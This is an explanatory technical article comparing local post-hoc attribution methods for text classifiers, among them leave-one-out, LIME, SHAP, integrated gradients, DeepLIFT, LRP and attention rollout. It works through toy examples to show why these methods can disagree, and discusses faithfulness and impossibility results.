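# Comparing local post-hoc explanation methods for text classifiers

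## Local explanations of text classifiers and how they are computed

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and people can't learn why a particular text got its class by reading those parameters. Local post-hoc explanation methods take one text at a time and give each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word pushed the classifier toward or away from the predicted class. Several such methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same decision.

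Take the review "Funny, charming, overlong" and a toy classifier whose rule anyone can check by hand. "Funny" and "charming" each add one point of praise, but the praise total cannot exceed 1. "Overlong" subtracts 0.3. A review with a score above zero counts as positive. This one scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the predicted class is positive. Two standard methods explain the prediction as follows:

| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
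|---|---|---|
| funny | 0 | 0.5 |
| charming | 0 | 0.5 |
| overlong | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The leave-one-out scores assign influence only to "overlong", which counts against the prediction, while the Shapley values attribute the prediction mainly to the two words of praise. Both columns are calculated correctly. This toy example is extreme, but Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found low agreement between most pairs of methods on classifiers trained for sentiment and sentence-pair tasks.

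### What the classifier computes, and what "local" and "post-hoc" exclude

Before a neural classifier processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and pieces of rarer words. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. In an encoder model such as BERT, successive layers update these vectors by self-attention. Each token's new vector combines the vectors of all the tokens in proportions called attention weights, which the network computes separately for each text. The classification step uses the final vector of CLS, a special token at the start of the text.

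A text classifier outputs one number per class. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) denotes the number for class $c$ by $f_c(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the sequence of embeddings. The raw numbers are logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. Explaining a prediction therefore requires choosing a class, usually the predicted one, and deciding whether to explain its logit or its probability. Each score in the explanation is for or against that class, so a word that counts toward "positive" may count against "negative".

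A local explanation covers one prediction on one text, while a global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a word that matters across a whole dataset may not matter in a given text, and vice versa. Some local methods, most famously anchors, return an if-then rule, while LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods return a list of scores.

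A post-hoc method explains a finished classifier without changing it. This excludes self-explaining models, which Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, describe as producing the explanation along with the prediction. A decision tree is the usual example, since a person can read off the path that led to the class. Such models are also called "inherently interpretable", but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat that description as a claim that needs testing. They cite attention, which researchers once considered inherently interpretable and later came to doubt.

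### Removing words: leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP

The simplest procedure deletes word $i$, runs the classifier again and records the drop in its output:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means that the word supported the class. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes deleting words one at a time as computationally prohibitive for modern networks, because every word needs its own run. This is a bigger problem for long documents than for a 20-word review, which takes 21 runs. Deletion also leaves a broken sentence. The "blank-out" variant in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) keeps the length of the text by replacing each token in turn with an "unknown word" token.

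Leave-one-out never removes two words together, which is why "funny" and "charming" both score zero in the toy review: either one alone fills the cap. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes many words at once:

1. Describe the text by a vector $z'$ with a 1 for every distinct word present.
2. Make $N$ variants of the text. For each, draw at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
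3. Run the classifier on every variant.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ to the classifier's outputs by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

LIME keeps the explanation short by first selecting $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refitting the linear model on those words alone. The other words get no score. The original version for text keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together, so a word that occurs twice gets a single score.

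The kernel width can change the scores substantially. On the toy review, suppose that $K$ is large enough to keep all three words. A kernel so narrow that only single deletions count gives the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and −0.3. If all eight possible variants count equally, the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3. Random sampling also makes the scores vary between runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods derived from LIME, lists this instability among LIME's known problems. More samples reduce it but require more classifier runs. Ribeiro and colleagues reported a timing with $N = 5000$, and Neely and colleagues used 1,000.

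SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $n$ words. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the words in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

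The formula averages the change from adding word $i$ over every possible order of building up the text one word at a time. In half of the orders, "funny" comes before "charming" and adds 1. In the other half, "charming" has already reached the cap, so "funny" adds nothing. The average is 0.5.

The values add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with no words known, here 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. LIME's linear model has the same additive form, $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$. Lundberg and Lee showed that within this form only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that absent features have a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much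 as before in every context.

An exact computation needs the output for every subset of words. A 20-word review has 1,048,576 of them, so in practice everyone approximates. One approach samples orders at random. Kernel SHAP instead reuses LIME's regression with no limit on the number of words and with these weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of words kept. For a 10-word text, a variant with one word or nine words gets weight 0.1, and a variant with five words gets about 0.0014. Nearly empty and nearly complete texts thus count most, whereas LIME's weights only shrink as more words go. Two faster versions use the network's internals: Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP on integrated gradients, both described below.

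$v(S)$ is hard to define because a classifier has no built-in output for a text with unknown words. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known words, then simplify by assuming that features are independent, or by filling the gaps with a fixed reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that conditioning on the known features and filling in reference values agree only when features are independent. Words in a sentence rarely are, so two programs that both report "SHAP values" may be computing different quantities.

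### Gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients

A neural network is differentiable, so one backward pass gives the partial derivative of $f_c$ with respect to every number in every embedding. The plain gradient score of a token is the size of its gradient vector. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use either the sum of absolute values or the sum of squares:

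$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c \rVert_1 \quad \text{or} \quad R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c \rVert_2^2$$

A large score means that a tiny shift in the embedding would change the output a lot. It does not measure how much of the current output is due to the word. The score also cannot be negative, because the norm discards the signs of the derivatives, although Agiollo and colleagues count this as a drawback of gradient analysis in general.

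Gradient × input keeps the sign by multiplying each derivative by the embedding value and adding up over the dimensions $d$:

$$R_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, interpret this as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the embedding is set to zero. The method therefore has an all-zero reference input, although the user never chose one. The estimate fails where the output is flat. If each word enters the toy classifier as 1 for present and 0 for absent, the uncapped praise total is 2, well past the cap. A small change to "funny" therefore doesn't affect the output, and the scores are again 0, 0 and −0.3.

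Integrated gradients address the flat regions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulate the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With an empty text as baseline, the praise total for the toy review reaches its cap halfway along the line. The gradient for "funny" is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its score is 0.5. The scores always sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

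Completeness also provides a way to check the computation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, though their translation example needed 100 to 1,000. They advised adding points if the scores do not add up to the total that completeness requires.

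The baseline is the harder choice. For text they recommended zero embeddings, though they conceded that a zero vector does not correspond to any real input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. In the translation example they zeroed everything except the start and end markers. Neely and colleagues instead used the padding token, which normally extends short texts to a common length.

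The 2017 paper also argued from axioms that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and offers other sets of axioms that do single out the method, but none of these results helps with choosing the baseline.

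### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a reference, but in a single step. The user runs the network once on the text and once on the reference, and the method records for every neuron the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations. It then assigns contributions $C$ that satisfy

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

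for each target neuron $t$. The ratio $m = C_{\Delta x \Delta t}/\Delta x$ is a multiplier. It plays the part of a derivative over a finite step, and multipliers combine through the layers by a chain rule, so one backward pass produces all the scores. For a nonlinear unit with one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$. In the toy classifier the uncapped praise total goes from 0 to 2 while the capped total goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore ½, and "funny" gets 0.5.

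Rescale can still produce misleading scores. When a network computes the minimum of two inputs, with zero as the reference for both, Rescale assigns all the credit to the smaller input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to bring the scores closer to Shapley values.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output $f_c(\mathbf{x})$ and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. In a linear layer each input neuron $i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

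$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ij}$ a weight and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Bias terms absorb part of the relevance, as Arras and colleagues note, so the word scores sum exactly to the logit only in a network without biases. For networks with piecewise linear activations, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient × input.

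Transformers (the family of networks that includes BERT) contain other operations that need their own rules, chiefly the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors. An early extension, which You and colleagues call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors. You and colleagues illustrate equal splitting with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4 = 24, the 4 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. LRP scores can therefore depend on how a programmer grouped the operations, even when the function is the same.

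LRP needs access to every operation in the network, but it doesn't necessarily require rewriting the network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an implementation that goes backward through the graph the differentiation library records during an ordinary forward pass. Arras and colleagues obtain AttnLRP from a modified gradient × input computation.

### Attention-based scores

Attention weights are there for the taking after any forward pass, but a single layer's weights link vectors that already mix several tokens. Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema, traces them back to the input. It averages the attention matrix $W$ over the heads (the parallel attention units of one layer) and mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because each layer adds its input to its output (the residual connection):

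$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

The CLS token's row of the final product contains the scores. Suppose in a one-layer network CLS attends to "overlong" with weight 0.6 and to "funny" and "charming" with 0.2 each. Rollout gives "overlong" 0.3, the other two words 0.1 each, and CLS itself the remaining 0.5.

Rollout scores are the same for the positive and the negative class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point for image transformers, and the formula has no class term for text either. Because the scores cannot be negative, they don't distinguish words that count against the prediction from words that count for it. The calculation also omits the value vectors and the feed-forward parts of each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as propagation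 through attention only, not as the exact evolution of the network's hidden states.

Layer-wise attention tracing (LAT), from Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, runs in the other direction. It starts with one unit of attention at the top and divides it among positions on the way down, separately for each head:

$$A_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \alpha^{(l)}_{i \to j}\,A_j^{(l+1)}$$

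Here $\alpha^{(l)}_{i \to j}$ is the weight that position $j$ in the upper part of layer $l$ gives to position $i$ below it. At the bottom, the method adds up the heads' amounts for each token, and Wu and colleagues then applied a softmax so that the scores of a text sum to 1. They left out the feed-forward layers and the residual connections to study attention itself. Both attention methods describe where a network routes information, and using them to explain a predicted class requires a further assumption.

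### Access, cost and settings

The table lists what each method requires. A forward pass computes the output from the text, and a backward pass carries derivatives or relevance from the output back to the embeddings. Besides the settings shown, every method except the attention-based ones requires choosing a class and whether to explain its logit or its probability.

| Method | Access needed | Passes for a text of $n$ words | Negative scores | Settings |
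|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | outputs | $n + 1$ forward | yes | deletion or replacement token |
| LIME | outputs | $N$ forward, e.g. 1,000 or 5,000 | yes | $N$, kernel width, distance, $K$, replacement, random seed |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs | one or more forward per sampled subset; $2^n$ subsets in all | yes | treatment of absent words, number of samples |
| Gradient norm | gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | no | norm |
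| Gradient × input | gradients, embeddings | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | none (implied zero reference) |
| Integrated gradients | gradients, embeddings | $m$ forward and backward, usually 20–300 | yes | baseline, $m$ |
| DeepLIFT | all activations | 2 forward, 1 backward | yes | reference, Rescale or RevealCancel |
| LRP | all operations | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | rule for each kind of layer, $\varepsilon$ |
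| Rollout, LAT | attention weights | 1 forward | no | treatment of heads and residual connections |

Methods that need only outputs work on any classifier, including one behind a company's interface. The rest require the network itself.

### From embedding dimensions and word pieces to words

Gradient methods, DeepLIFT and LRP first produce one number per embedding dimension, which gives hundreds for each token. To get one score per token, researchers usually sum signed scores, as in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), and take a norm of plain gradients. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) compared LRP and gradients in one experiment, using a sum for LRP and the squared norm for gradients, so only the LRP word scores could be negative.

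When a tokenizer splits words into pieces, a second step must combine the piece scores into word scores. Suppose that it splits "overlong" into "over" and "long", with scores of +0.2 and −0.5. The sum is −0.3, the mean is −0.15, and taking the score with the largest absolute value gives −0.5. Summing is better justified for methods whose scores add up to the output, because it preserves the total. Arras and colleagues chose their two gradient norms with additivity in mind. Sums of absolute values and sums of squares both add across pieces, while an ordinary Euclidean length does not.

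For removal methods, it is safer to remove a whole word at once than piece by piece. "Funny" and "charming" each have a leave-one-out score of 0, but deleting both lowers the toy classifier's score by 1. Two pieces of one word can behave the same way. Special tokens also get scores, and whoever ranks the words has to decide whether to drop them first.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

When two lists conflict, one can be better than the other in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people.

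Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a faithful explanation that looks absurd. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", message-header words that have nothing to do with religion and that no annotator would have marked as reasons. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could have learned to use the word as a shortcut. These counts make the explanation credible, regardless of how sensible it looks.

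The opposite case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted content words would signal a correct prediction, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier works. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, which they regard as possibly the worst outcome. They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

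Faithfulness is still hard to define because there is no agreed definition of a network's reasoning process. In the toy example the whole decision rule is known, and both columns of scores describe it correctly, since removing "funny" alone has no effect and adding it to a text without "charming" has one. Neely and colleagues suspect that the same is true of real classifiers, and that a ranking of words may capture so little of the model's behaviour that many different rankings are equally faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

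## Why methods can differ on the same prediction

Methods disagree partly because of numerical error, for example when LIME uses too few samples or integrated gradients uses too few points. Theoretical work mostly concerns the disagreement that remains when every score is exact. This remaining disagreement comes from choices about which output to explain, what to compare the text with, how to remove words, which altered texts to consider, and how to divide credit among words that act together. A classifier with a three-word vocabulary is enough to show the effect of each choice.

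### One classifier and several correct answers

Suppose that a classifier computes

$$f = 0.3c + 0.7\,(a \text{ OR } b)$$

The letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the words "superb", "brilliant" and "short". Each is 1 if its word is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and $(a \text{ OR } b)$ is 1 if the text contains "superb", "brilliant" or both. The output is 1 for a review with all three words and 0 for an empty text.

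Deleting either "superb" or "brilliant" from the full review doesn't change the output, because the other word is still there. Deleting "short" lowers the output by 0.3, so the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.3. Taking a gradient requires extending OR to fractional values, which $a + b - ab$ does. The derivative with respect to $a$ is then $0.7(1-b)$, which is zero when $b = 1$, so the gradient at the input is also 0, 0 and 0.3.

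Shapley values split the credit between "superb" and "brilliant", as they did between "funny" and "charming" in the toy review, so each gets 0.35. Integrated gradients, with an empty text as the baseline, average the derivative $0.7(1-\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, which also gives 0.35. Both methods give 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3.

Now fit a linear model in the manner of LIME. Make many copies of the review, keep each word independently with probability $p$, and regress the outputs on the words kept. Because the words are independent, the coefficient of $a$ is the average output with "superb" minus the average output without it. With "superb", the OR term is always 1. Without it, the term is 1 only if "brilliant" survived, which happens with probability $p$. Hence

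$$w_a = w_b = 0.7\,(1-p), \qquad w_c = 0.3$$

| Method | superb | brilliant | short | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, gradient at the input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | short |
| Linear fit, $p = 0.9$ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.3 | short |
| Linear fit, $p = 0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | superb, brilliant |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | superb, brilliant |
| Linear fit, $p = 0.1$ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.3 | superb, brilliant |

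The ranking reverses at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57. As $p$ approaches 1, the fit approaches the leave-one-out scores. As $p$ approaches 0, the score of "superb" approaches 0.7, its effect when added to an empty text. LIME's kernel width has a similar influence. As in the toy review, the differences are not due to an error in any method.

### The output, the baseline and the missing words

The choice of output can reverse the ranking even when the method stays the same. Suppose the classifier calls a review positive when $f$ exceeds 0.8. A positive review then needs "short" and at least one of the other two words. Shapley values computed for this yes-or-no decision instead of for $f$ are 0.67 for "short" and 0.17 for each of the others, because "short" tips the decision in every order where it does not come first. A steep softmax, which turns moderate differences in logits into probabilities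 near 0 or 1, can have almost the same effect.

Changing the baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is a text with only the word "brilliant", the output rises by 0.3 between the baseline and the review, and integrated gradients assign all of it to "short". The scores are then 0, 0 and 0.3, the same as for leave-one-out. A similar example uses $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where integrated gradients give ½ and ½ with (0, 0) as the baseline, and 0 and 1 with (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey, who present this example, regard both answers as valid because each compares the input with a different baseline.

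When words are correlated, the scores also depend on how SHAP treats unknown words. Suppose a fourth word, "runtime", occurs in exactly the same training texts as "short", 10% of the total, and the classifier ignores it. If SHAP fills in unknown words with draws from the training texts, regardless of the known words, "short" gets 0.27 and "runtime" gets 0. The conditional version, which uses the expected output given the known words, gives each 0.135 because the presence of one word reveals the presence of the other.

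Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues, who recommend ignoring correlations in almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. They also cite Aas and colleagues, who prefer the conditional version for risk management because the other version runs the model on inputs that never occur. This objection has some force for text, because a review with every third word missing is unlike anything in the training data.

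### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put most of these choices into one formula. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed simple models, in practice linear ones. The random variable $\xi$ alters the input, its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ there. Han and colleagues proved that eight methods solve this problem with different neighbourhoods and losses. Six of them appear here:

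| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (occlusion) | changes that single out one feature at a time | squared error |
| LIME | random removals, weighted by an exponential kernel | squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | random removals, weighted by the Shapley kernel | squared error |
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | the whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | gradient matching |
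| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | the whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |

In gradient matching, $g$ is fitted to the slope of $f$ instead of its output. The remaining two methods are SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on such copies. DeepLIFT does not fit the scheme, and the eight methods do not include LRP or any attention-based score.

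Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this view. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation imitates $f$ in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The theorem requires only that the loss be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ match. If $f$ is itself in $\mathcal{G}$, the bound is trivial because $d$ is zero, and one explanation can be right everywhere.

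In the three-word example, every linear model has an error of at least 0.175 on at least one of the eight possible texts. The leave-one-out scores correspond to $g = 0.7 + 0.3c$, which is exact for the full review and for single deletions but off by 0.7 when both "superb" and "brilliant" are removed. The Shapley values correspond to $g = 0.35a + 0.35b + 0.3c$, which is exact when the text has both words or neither, and off by 0.35 when it has only one. The theorem implies that a request for the best explanation is incomplete unless it specifies a neighbourhood, but it does not imply that two given methods must disagree on a given text.

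Han and colleagues propose choosing a method with a test they call model recovery. When the classifier is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$, the explanation should reproduce it. If the inputs are continuous and the classifier is linear, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the classifier's weights, while the other five methods return the weights multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or leave-one-out when the inputs can only be 0 or 1.

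None of the eight methods was found suitable for discrete inputs in general. This is a problem for text because a word position can hold any of thousands of words, and a method that only deletes words doesn't show what the classifier would do if "superb" became "dreadful". Researchers avoid the problem by representing a text either as a list of present and absent words or as continuous embeddings. Each representation suits some of the methods and excludes others.

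Han and colleagues experimented only on tabular data, using one dataset on national life expectancy and one on home-equity credit. They checked how well each method identified unimportant features by altering the features it ranked lowest and measuring the change in the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A test that alters inputs therefore favours methods whose neighbourhood resembles the test's alterations.

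### What a set of scores leaves open

Scores can also hide differences between classifiers. The following three classifiers have the same Shapley values for the full review, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, and integrated gradients with an empty baseline give the same numbers:

| Classifier | Score of "superb" | Drop in output if "superb" goes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3c + 0.7\,(a \text{ OR } b)$ | 0.35 | 0 |
| $0.3c + 0.35a + 0.35b$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
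| $0.3c + 0.7\,(a \text{ AND } b)$ | 0.35 | 0.7 |

A reader can't tell from the scores which classifier produced them or what deleting "superb" would do. Leave-one-out measures the effect of that deletion, but it gives the OR classifier the same scores as $0.7 + 0.3c$, which ignores "superb" and "brilliant".

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers methods that satisfy completeness and are linear. A method is linear if, whenever $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

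The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the inputs are continuous, there is an interval around the feature's current value in which to study the model, and the baseline has some weight outside the part of that interval under study. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

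Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to small changes in one feature, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Any decision rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct decisions under the two hypotheses, each calculated for the model that makes it lowest. In this worst case, the scores are no better than a coin flip. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing the function further away, which lets them give the feature's score any value. The plain gradient does not depend on distant behaviour, and they show that it always detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

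Worst cases may not be typical of trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was near chance. The theorem can apply to a whole token, because embeddings are continuous and the theorem extends to groups of features. It does not directly cover features that only record whether a word is present, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over only to discrete features with more than a few values. They recommend answering a specific question by running the model on altered inputs. Testing the effect of deleting a single word takes one extra run.

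Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. It does not compare methods with each other, but Sarpong and Commey interpret it as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, but Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe the theorem as a proof that these two properties cannot coexist.

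In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use a weaker criterion than whether an explanation answers a particular question. They start with all functions in a class that give the observed prediction and keep only those that would also get the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random samples of other inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the original set could. Otherwise, the user learns nothing from it about predictions on other inputs.

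By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when the gradients are bounded. They become informative if the rate at which they can change is also limited. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The same is true of anchors, except that a rule that always holds is informative for trees of any depth. Knowing more about the classifier beforehand can therefore make the same scores more useful.

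Günther and colleagues state their theory for tabular data, and their proof for SHAP depends on this. The proof uses the fact that the scores at one point depend only on the overall average and on points that share at least one exact feature value with it. Random points almost never share a value when the columns are continuous. But two texts described by present and absent words almost always share one, even if it is only the absence of a rare word, so the proof does not carry over directly to text.

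### Correlated features and retrained classifiers

Caraker and colleagues study conflicting rankings that arise from a different source, retraining a model with another random seed. They consider global importance, which gives each feature one number for the whole model. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either with about the same accuracy, so one run ranks feature $j$ above $k$ and another ranks $k$ above $j$. A single ranking that places one of them higher must be wrong about one of the models. A ranking therefore cannot be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair) at the same time.

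In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features were then reported as tied. Their evidence comes mostly from tabular data, and the theorem does not concern two methods applied to one prediction, but it does matter for how to compare methods. If "superb" and "brilliant" usually occur together, two classifiers trained on the same reviews may rely on different words. Applying LIME to one classifier and SHAP to the other would then make a difference between the classifiers look like a difference between the methods.

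### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey trace differences between scores to five choices: the value function (the output assigned to each set of known words), the reference, the path from reference to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing relevance back through a network. They conclude that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that two methods share the first four. Otherwise it reflects the choices. They propose four steps before anyone reports a disagreement:

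1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or word pieces.
2. Compare the value functions and baselines.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with more samples or integration points.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks leave no difference that could explain it.

The protocol would prevent many false alarms, but the principle behind it is too strict. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows that a difference in choices can reveal something exact about the model. It covers methods that mask features, not gradients or LRP, and distinguishes three ways of treating interactions. A pure effect is the change from adding a feature when all others are absent. A full effect is the change from removing it when all others are present, as in leave-one-out. Shapley values are partial effects,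 which divide each interaction among the features involved. For "superb", the pure, full and partial effects are 0.7, 0 and 0.35.

If two methods mask features in the same way, their scores for feature $i$ differ by a weighted sum of interactions:

$$\phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i) = \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} w_S\, \Delta(S)$$

$\Delta(S)$ is the part of the output due to the features in $S$ acting together, beyond what smaller groups explain. For "superb" and "brilliant", it is the output with both words, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither, which gives 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7. The full effect of "superb" is therefore 0.7 lower than its pure effect, and its Shapley value is 0.35 lower. Someone who saw only the pure effect of 0.7 and the full effect of 0 could infer that another word can stand in for "superb". Herbinger and colleagues show that when two methods treat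 interactions alike but only one accounts for correlations when masking, the difference between them comes from dependence between features.

Their method, GRANITE, looks for regions of the data in which two kinds of scores agree. It splits the data repeatedly, as a decision tree does, and chooses the splits that most reduce the disagreement. In the three-word example, the split would be on "brilliant". Among texts with that word, adding or removing "superb" has no effect, so all three scores for "superb" are 0. Among texts without it, all three are 0.7. But "brilliant" is constant within each region, so it gets no score there. For the full review, the regional explanation gives a nonzero score only to "short", and the reader needs the region's definition to learn that "brilliant" mattered.

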